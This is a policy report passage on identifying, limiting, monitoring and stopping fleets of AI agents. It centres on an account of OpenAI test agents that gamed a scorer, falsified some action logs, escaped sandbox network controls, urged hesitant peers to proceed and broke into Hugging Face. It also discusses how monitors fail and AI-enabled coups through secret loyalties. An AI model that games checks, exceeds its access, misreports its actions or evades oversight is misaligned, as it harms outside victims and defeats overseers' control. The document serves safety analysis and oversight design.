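| Identifier to a legal name | The account records of the issuer | The account is stolen or in a false name, or the issuer has deleted the record |

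People and companies routinely give agents their own login details, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency. The website then records the agent's actions as the customer's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a credential that identifies both the user who gave permission and the agent that used it, so that the log shows both.

The second link is the least developed. Chan and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth credential works for one service and cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. According to NIST, engineers are still working on specifications for passing authority down a chain of agents and reducing it at each step.

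A fleet can also break a rule that each of its agents obeys. If the travel company lets each of 1,000 sub-agents spend €500, they can spend €500,000 in total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the system reserves the amount of each purchase against a shared total before issuing a single-use credential, so two sub-agents can't both spend the last €500.

All of this assumes that the agent shows its credential. An agent that has broken out of a test or is following a hacker's hidden instructions has no reason to. It is more reliable for the deployer's network gateway, which the agent cannot alter, to attach the identifier to all outgoing traffic. That would help with accidents at honest companies, but not with a malicious deployer, who also controls the gateway.

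### Cancelling an agent's authority

A deployer can end an agent's authority by letting its credential expire or by publishing a cancellation that websites look up. Short-lived credentials are simpler because the website only has to check the time. At one request every ten seconds, a thief who copies a credential can make 360 requests if it is valid for an hour, or 30 if it is valid for five minutes. With credentials copied from 1,000 agents, the totals are 360,000 and 30,000.

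NIST warns that many deployers give agents that run only for moments access keys that last for months. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it. A newer method, proof of possession, ties the credential to a secret that stays with its rightful holder, so a copied credential is useless without that secret.

Cancelling one agent should also cancel everything it started, which is possible only if records link each agent to what it started. Users can accidentally break that link. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who copies the text of an old session into a new one. The new instance continues the same work, but the provider can't tell that the two are related unless it compares their contents. Their 2025 paper leaves open when an issuer should revoke a certificate, and mentions that claims about an agent's future behaviour become less reliable the longer the agent runs.

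### What the website can check

Websites have traditionally limited automated visitors by network address. If a site allows 60 requests a minute from each address, a fleet with 1,000 addresses can send 60,000 a minute, while all the students at a university with one shared address must share 60.

Signed requests give a website a better basis for counting. The company that operates the agents publishes a public key and uses the matching private key to sign parts of each request, such as the destination and the time. The website verifies the signature with the public key. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines the format. Payment companies are adopting related methods. *Provable Authority* reports that Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and that Google's payment protocol requires the user to sign an approval tied to the contents of the purchase.

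If a model provider signs requests for all its customers, the website can identify only the provider. Blocking that provider would stop an abusive fleet but also every other customer's agents. To set a limit per deployer, the site needs a code shared by all of that deployer's agents. The fleet with 1,000 addresses would then get 60 requests a minute in total.

If a deployer's code were the same everywhere, websites could use it to track the deployer from site to site, much as they track people with cookies. The provider could prevent this by giving each website a different code for the same deployer. But then two websites attacked by the same fleet could not tell from their logs that they had a common attacker, and would have to ask the provider.

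Limits per deployer also fail when one party poses as thousands, as in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported. Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, address this by proving that an account belongs to a distinct human without revealing which one. A trusted issuer gives each person at most one credential. The person's device then uses cryptography to show each website a separate, permanent pseudonym. The site can allow one account per pseudonym, and neither other sites nor the issuer can follow the person's activity.

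| What the visitor presents | What the website learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A rough location or organisation | Whether one person or thousands are behind it |
| Signature of the model provider | Which company's service sent the request | The deployer |
| Signature plus a code for that site | That the same deployer has come before | The deployer's name |
| Delegation credential | The agent, its permissions and usually an account | Depends on how much the user discloses |
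| Personhood credential | That a distinct human holds the account | The name, and whether a person or an agent is typing |

The last row is a limitation for sites that want only human visitors, but South and colleagues see a use for it. A site could admit agents if each acts for a verified person, which would help people who can't or don't want to use the site themselves. This caps the number of accounts a fleet can use. The app studio that ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles would have needed 4,700 people's credentials. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, the studio would have paid $94,000. The credential therefore makes deception expensive but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't give victims the name of anyone to pursue.

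### Agents without identification

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. They think services should still admit agents without IDs but could limit how fast those agents act. Their 2025 paper also proposes rewarding cooperation with a separate entrance for agents that has higher limits and a simpler interface. During an incident such as a spreading AI worm, the service could close that entrance and leave the human one open.

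Linking each agent to a responsible person depends on recognising agents that use interfaces meant for people. CAPTCHAs have become unreliable, and NIST acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer. Any restriction on unidentified agents therefore also affects people who want to stay anonymous, including whistleblowers. A bank can accept this because it already identifies its customers, but a discussion forum may not want to.

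Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that carries no ID. An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. When the agent passes the text to its model, the signal ends up in the model provider's logs. The investigator sends the signal and the exact time to each provider, which searches the sessions that were active then.

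An invented reference number in a support message is enough if the deployer is careless but honest. A malicious deployer could remove the number by having another program rewrite all incoming text. In that case, the investigator uses traits that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. A secret combination of these traits can identify a session even though no single trait can. If each of five traits occurs independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, all five occur together in one in 100,000. A search of a million sessions would still find about ten innocent matches, so it produces a list of candidates for people to examine.

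The deployer would have to suppress nearly every trait on the investigator's full list to be certain of avoiding a match. Chocron and colleagues used 30 traits for conversations. If a match required three of them, the deployer would have to remove 28, and the agent would lose much of the information it needs to reply convincingly. They report that detection was near-perfect for the simple signals when nobody tried to evade it, and robust for the subtler ones under attack. However, the conversations were synthetic, and the hacking tests used 15 purpose-built exercises.

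The method also requires the investigator to reach the agent while it is active or guess where it will go next. The provider must have kept a record of the session, which it may not have done for customers whose prompts it does not store. If a deployer runs the model on its own hardware, there is no provider to ask.

### Guidance and binding law

Most of what governments published on agent identity by late 2026 is guidance. In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The February draft drew more than 600 responses. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project concentrates on agents within businesses. For now, it does not cover outside agents from untrusted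 sources, which matter most to a victim.

NIST followed in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. A practical guide is still to come, and NIST's wider programme on agent standards is also meant to produce voluntary guidelines, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

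In January 2026, Singapore published a model governance framework for agents, which is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. In Britain, four regulators issued a joint paper in March. Mondaq reports that the paper calls for auditable records and for businesses to tell consumers when they use agents. It also reports that the regulators say the paper does not indicate policy, and that they mainly plan more research and discussion. Existing consumer law does bind British deployers, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

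The EU AI Act is binding and requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not tell them whose system it is. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, find that only model providers have to address misuse, while companies that build agents from those models face only general cybersecurity requirements. They also find no guidance on harm that arises from interactions between agents when no single output is dangerous. Ansari cites Kontosis's related criticism that the Act places duties on developers but largely leaves open who is responsible for harm after release.

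China's binding registration duties apply to AI services. Companies whose generative AI can influence public opinion must file their algorithms with the internet regulator. Since September 2025, content generated by these services must also carry hidden metadata identifying the provider. Neither rule requires deployers to list the agents they run. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems has the same limit, because a single entry covers every running copy of a system.

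### A register of large fleets

A government could go further and require deployers of large fleets to register. It would first have to decide how to count agents that may exist for only seconds. The number of agents started is a poor measure. A deployer that keeps 1,000 agents running, each for 30 seconds, starts 2.88 million a day, though it does no more work than one with 1,000 permanent agents. Queueing theory provides a fairer measure:

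**average number running = agents started per second × average lifetime in seconds**

Here, 33.3 starts per second times 30 seconds gives 1,000. An average has its own blind spot, however, because it hides short bursts:

| Fleet over 30 days | Agents started | Average running | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 permanent agents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 at a time, 30 seconds each | 86.4 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
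| 10,000 agents for one hour | 10,000 | 14 | 10,000 |

A rule would therefore need both an average and a peak. Model providers could estimate the average from the tokens they already bill. A busy coding agent writing 1,200 tokens a minute produces about 52 million in 30 days, so a threshold of 1,000 agents corresponds to about 52 billion output tokens. That much work would cost about $15 million a month at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Few deployers spend that much, so the register would be short.

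The token threshold would also miss fleets that do harm with few tokens, such as the dating operation, which probably used less than a twentieth of the threshold. Lowering it enough to catch them would also cover many software companies. It would be better to add a second trigger, such as operating more than 100 accounts on services meant for people. No model provider can count those accounts, so the deployer would have to declare them.

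A fleet register could have one record per deployer, since registering each agent would be pointless at 86 million starts a month. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype public registry for AI systems that contribute to research, where each record includes the model, its version and the human operator. A deployer's record could include the same details, plus a contact who answers at any hour and the public key that its agents use to sign requests. Administrators of a website under attack could look up the key and reach that contact within minutes. The rest of the record should stay confidential, because a public list of who runs which agents would help attackers choose targets.

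A malicious deployer would not register voluntarily. The law could require providers to refuse service above the threshold to anyone without a registration number, but an owner could keep a fleet of 7,400 agents under the threshold by splitting it among eight accounts. The law could also make it an offence to run a large undeclared fleet. Prosecutors might prove that offence more easily than the harm the fleet caused, but they would still have to find the owner first.

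The case for a register therefore rests on honest deployers whose agents malfunction. They have no reason to hide and can stop their agents faster than any victim can. A small register with a high threshold would be cheap and useful for them.

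## Supervising and stopping a fleet

Deployers can stop a malfunctioning fleet quickly only if they notice the malfunction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant them to work alone and without the internet. But the agents shared one internal service, from which they installed software packages.

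The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. On 8 July, one that was stuck left a request for help in the package service, and others found it and replied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety research group. By their count, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used this unsanctioned message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

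The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

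OpenAI had several chances to intervene, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
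| 5 July | The package service failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents' files contained credentials Hugging Face had already replaced, which linked the two investigations.

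The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, which suggests that many had both motives. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got it.

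The other disagreement is about falsified records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all seemed to be small trials. Even small trials matter because most ways of supervising a fleet rely on accurate logs.

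OpenAI set the dates the outside investigation covered and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the company's claims about what its newer safeguards would have caught have no independent confirmation.

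### Budgets and limits on new agents

A budget can cap the tokens, spending or running time of each agent or of the whole fleet. A fleet budget uses a central counter to total every agent's use. If 1,000 agents may each use 50 million tokens, together they can use 50 billion. A fleet budget of 10 billion would stop them all when the average agent had used a fifth of its own budget.

OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning tokens were more likely to use the message board, so smaller individual budgets would probably have kept many agents off it. But smaller budgets would not have capped what the group could do. When the agent that started the board was close to using up its budget, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Other agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give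 the other agents useful information.

A fleet budget would have limited all of this, but OpenAI wanted to see what its models could do with a lot of compute, so it would have set the budget high. A limit on the total compute used on each task might have worked better, because the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Withdrawing a task after many failures would have removed much of the reason to cheat, although OpenAI would then have been slower to notice when a new model could solve it.

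Deployers can also limit how many agents an agent may start. If each may start b others, and the chain may go d steps deep, the largest possible fleet is:

**total agents = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d**

If one agent starts ten others, and each new agent does the same, there are 1,111 agents after three steps and 11,111 after four. The number of steps therefore needs a limit, as well as the number of agents each one can start. Neither limit would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI's researchers had started the agents themselves and the agents recruited each other. A cap on how many agents shared one environment would have been more useful.

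### Isolation and approved channels

A fleet of n agents has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 1,200 agents have 719,400 possible channels between them, more than any supervisor can watch. If OpenAI had divided the agents into 24 groups of 50, each with its own package service, there would have been 29,400 possible channels, or 96% fewer, and one agent's discovery could have reached at most 49 others.

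Routing all messages through one approved hub also reduces the number of connections to watch, to 1,200, and lets the deployer read or block any message. This only helps if the agents have no other way to communicate, and OpenAI had believed its agents had none. According to Wijk and colleagues, the package service was not designed to keep users from communicating, and the agents could post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install software. OpenAI's rebuild in July erased the old messages, but the agents had a new message board within three days.

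Fully separating the agents would probably have prevented an attack on this scale. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But separation would not have contained every agent, since on 9 July a single agent got round OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI has since added a second, independent layer of network isolation for high-risk work, so one failure should no longer be enough for an agent to get out.

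An approved channel can also carry bad instructions. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent hesitated because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, and another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One asked the board before emailing the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea when another agent objected. A deployer could reduce the danger by specifying which agents may give orders and training the rest to treat all other messages only as information.

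Agents could also have a channel for reporting problems to people. Some of the agents that considered raising an alarm saw no way to do it. Such a channel would be easy to set up, but it might have gone unused because so few agents thought of alerting anyone.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service, and in June agents exploited a flaw that let them turn that credential into administrator access. Separate credentials would at least have made it easier to tell which agent was responsible.

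Stricter privileges inside OpenAI alone would probably not have prevented the July attack. After the outage and before the attack, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. The agents entered Hugging Face with credentials that its users had accidentally exposed on the public internet, which OpenAI's rules could not restrict. Tighter privileges at Hugging Face might have slowed the agents, which went from running commands in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

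### How much people can review

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents takes 30 consequential actions per agent per hour, and a person needs one minute to review each:

**1,000 × 30 × 1 minute = 30,000 minutes of review per hour = 500 reviewers**

A fleet runs day and night, so the deployer would need about 2,100 employees working 40-hour weeks. One minute is also optimistic, because Wijk and colleagues found the agents' messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Even at a minute each, one person would need about seven months of full-time work to read the 70,000 messages and files from the board.

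A deployer can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders. If one action in 100 needs approval, five reviewers at a time are enough. But someone has to sort the actions first, and an agent that hides what it is doing can get a harmful action into the unreviewed group.

Reviewing a random 1% of all actions takes the same amount of work. By the formula for repeated attempts, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one action from a campaign of 300 harmful ones, but only a 1% chance of including one isolated harmful action, such as the deletion of a database. Sampling is therefore better for finding organised misconduct than for preventing a sudden accident.

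In the message board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, so a 1% sample of all actions would almost certainly have included at least one message. The reviewer would still have had to recognise that message's importance. OpenAI's staff saw message-board activity in May and June, and the tests continued.

### AI reviewers with the same faults

Since people can check so little, OpenAI is extending a system in which an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been fast enough in July, because the message board had existed for more than two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face.

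OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of misconduct. The monitors would also catch less if future agents learned to keep their plans out of their written reasoning.

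False alarms could overwhelm the staff. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 30,000 actions per hour, it would raise 30 false alarms an hour. At half an hour each, checking them would occupy 15 people at all times.

Adding more AI reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses a harmful action with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

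**chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Some correlation is likely, since the experiments with repeated attempts showed that language models often fail on the same tasks. Adding more copies of the same model can't catch the actions that every copy misses.

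The investigation itself showed how an AI reviewer can go wrong. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse some 1,300 transcripts, although about 5% of the attackers were copies of that model. The rest were copies of an unreleased research model. One reviewing agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

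GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it reviewed. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

The investigators found no sign that the reviewers lied, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie. They did not have a different model repeat the work, so it is unclear how many errors came from the reviewers' similarity to the attackers and how many from the difficulty of the task.

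Even so, Wijk and colleagues say they could not have investigated so much data in the time without AI review, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the work of detecting and analysing the attack. To reduce the faults that the reviewer shares with the agents, a deployer could use an AI reviewer from another developer, although this would mean showing sensitive logs to a competitor. It could also have people check a random sample of the actions the AI approved. Fixed rules, such as blocking any connection to an unlisted address, also help because they apply however an agent justifies its action.

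### Stopping in stages

Stopping every agent at once protects outsiders fastest, but it can leave payments or database changes half finished and destroy evidence. In a staged shutdown, the deployer first pauses the suspect agents and saves their records. It then pauses every agent with the same task or model, cancels their credentials and cuts their network access. If it still can't explain what happened, it stops the whole fleet. Outsiders remain at risk during this process, so an attack in progress justifies skipping the early stages.

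OpenAI's shutdown took ten days. Between the alert on 19 July and when OpenAI stopped the first tests, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, that OpenAI kept in a cloud service. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI halted training and inference for that model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which suggests that it lacked a complete list of where its models were running. OpenAI also delayed some large training runs.

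Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. They included the most important coordinators, and the attack soon shrank. Stopping the coordinators can therefore disrupt a fleet, but some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

Whatever agents have stored also remains after they are stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. A shutdown therefore has to include replacing every key the agents could have copied and removing their files, or the next fleet can use them.

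OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by task, type of agent or type of work, and to stop them automatically if nobody answers an alert. Faster tools would have shortened the events of 19 July. They would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face unless OpenAI had used them earlier, and in June its staff decided they did not need to stop. A rule keeping tests off until someone has explained any unapproved communication between agents would probably have helped more.

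### Who is legally responsible

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why OpenAI has not faced charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the internet in 1988.

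A jury convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, although he said he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris had intended his program to enter other people's computers, and the law's main offences require intentional access. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. Failing to act on warnings may have been careless, but carelessness does not meet the law's requirement of intent.

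A deployer can be liable for negligence even if it intended no harm and none of its agents broke a rule. Suppose 1,000 agents each stay within the request limit their deployer has set, but they all visit a small shop's website at once and it goes down. The shop would sue the deployer, because an agent is not a legal person, and the court would ask whether a careful deployer would have limited the fleet's total requests.

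The deployer therefore could not escape liability just by showing that each agent stayed within its limit. The shop would still have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that reasonable care would have prevented it. After July 2026, deployers will find it harder to argue that unapproved cooperation between agents was unforeseeable.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

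What a deployer "knows" is less clear when the knowledge is spread over a fleet. In a 1987 case about unreported cash transactions, a US appeals court treated a bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. If courts applied that idea to agents, they might treat OpenAI as having known about the attack as soon as its agents wrote about it. The case concerned human employees, so extending it to agents is speculative.

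Strict liability would make the deployer pay for any harm its fleet caused, however careful the deployer had been. This would give deployers a strong reason to supervise their agents, and victims would not need to reconstruct what went wrong inside another company. But careful deployers would also have to pay when their agents failed because of a hidden fault in someone else's model.

The EU has strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

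Insurance may not cover the losses a fleet causes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. Cyber insurance may cover some of the losses, but the payout can depend on whether the fleet's actions count as one event or many.

Suppose an insurance policy requires the deployer to pay the first $100,000 of losses from each event, after which the insurer pays up to $1 million. A fleet then causes $50,000 of damage at each of 100 companies. If this counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million of the $5 million. If it counts as 100 events, each loss is below $100,000 and the insurer pays nothing. A fault in one popular model could also cause claims from thousands of customers at once, which makes it hard for insurers to set a price.

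Rules on incident reporting apply mainly to model developers. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear how far this applies to a research model that a company never released. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can count only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

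By those definitions, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the message board in May or the compromised package service in early July, because neither had yet harmed anyone outside the company. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Companies could do this voluntarily, but an investigator who depends on the company for access has a reason to be cautious. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge being aware of this pressure while drafting their report, but they stand by its conclusions.

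## Fleets run inside AI companies

The model that did most to drive the attack on Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI research model, according to Axios, and OpenAI's customers had no access to it. A company's use of its own models, released or not, is called internal deployment. Most controls on customers do not apply to internal deployment because the AI company is both the supplier and the user.

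Identity checks on account holders do not cover the company's own researchers, who do not need to open accounts. The company sets the rate limits and spending caps, and can lift them for its own staff. It can also switch off a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did for the July test. The company bills no customer for the tokens its own agents use, so the only count of those tokens is the company's.

Cloud companies are a partial check on OpenAI and Anthropic. They know how much computing capacity each one rents, but not whether the tokens it generates go to paying customers or to its own agents. Google and Meta are largely free of even this check because they own so many chips.

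New kinds of behaviour can also appear inside a company first. OpenAI describes internal tests of a model built to work on one task for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. In one test, it also found a significantly better way to train a small language model, which is the kind of work AI companies want from their agents.

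### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 of its agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure excludes agents on other platforms and probably also those that Anthropic was training or testing. Agents in tests can be numerous, as OpenAI launched tens of thousands for its July test.

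At ten agents per chip, 30,000 agents need only about 3,000 H100s. But a customer who ran 30,000 busy coding agents at GPT-6 Astra's public prices would pay about $450 million a month, more than 2,000 times the standard spending cap at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

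Anthropic based these percentages on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that its own models did the rating, so any tendency of Claude to overstate its own contribution would raise the percentages. They also describe how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work gets done. A company could let Claude lead a quarter of its tasks and still wait just as long for the other three-quarters.

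No outsider is known to have verified either the 30,000-agent figure or the 26% figure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other AI companies could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it.

The monitoring figures show that people see little of such a fleet's work. Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions, or about 45 per agent per hour if they all came from the 30,000 agents. It blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. A second system reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

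A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour. Fifty transcripts a week are too few to show which is true, particularly because the automated systems choose which ones people read.

### Research that could outrun safety work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that recursive self-improvement may never happen. But AI could cause problems for oversight well before then, just by speeding up research.

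Suppose a company develops a new model every six months, including six weeks of testing for dangerous behaviour. If agents cut the cycle to three months but the tests still take six weeks, testing will take up nearly half of each cycle instead of about a quarter. The company will then have a stronger reason to shorten the tests, especially if its competitors are also moving faster.

AI companies and outside researchers have disagreed about the size of the speed-up. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require its staff's productivity to rise about ten times more than it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as a 40-fold speed-up in staff work and guesses that five-fold would be enough. Redwood was also sceptical of the reported four-fold gain in productivity.

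A simple formula shows how much depends on this disagreement:

**overall speed-up = (speed-up of staff work)^α**

Here α measures how strongly progress depends on labour rather than other inputs, such as chips for experiments. If a 40-fold speed-up in labour doubles the pace of progress, α is about 0.19, and staff who work four times as fast make progress 1.3 times as fast. If a five-fold speed-up doubles the pace, α is about 0.43, and the same staff make progress 1.8 times as fast.

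METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning. METR pointed out that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

The best evidence so far came in November 2026, after Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, staff and test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Globaia, summarizing the findings, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible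 for about 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

This weakens the earlier case against a doubling but does not show that progress will stay twice as fast. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure, and causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The Decoder reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which would limit the benefit of having agents write more code.

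The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and he quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence is. Mowshowitz also concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, so the case for continuing acceleration depends partly on models the public can't test.

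A doubling over the past year is plausible, and enough to justify faster safety tests even if the pace later falls. One reply to the wider concern is that agents can also speed up safety research. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Automation therefore did not crowd out safety work that week.

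The figures cover a single week, and press accounts differ on what work was counted. Mint describes it as safety work in general, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as safety monitoring. Computing power used to monitor 30,000 agents may prevent accidents today without making the next model safer.

### A workforce that answers to a few people

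The other main argument for oversight is that the people in charge of the agents could use them to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could seize power without them.

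The report emphasizes the risk of leaders having exclusive access to the strongest systems, which internal deployment gives them. It also warns that an AI system could have a secret loyalty, where someone has trained it to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Agents with such a loyalty could pass it on if they help train the next model.

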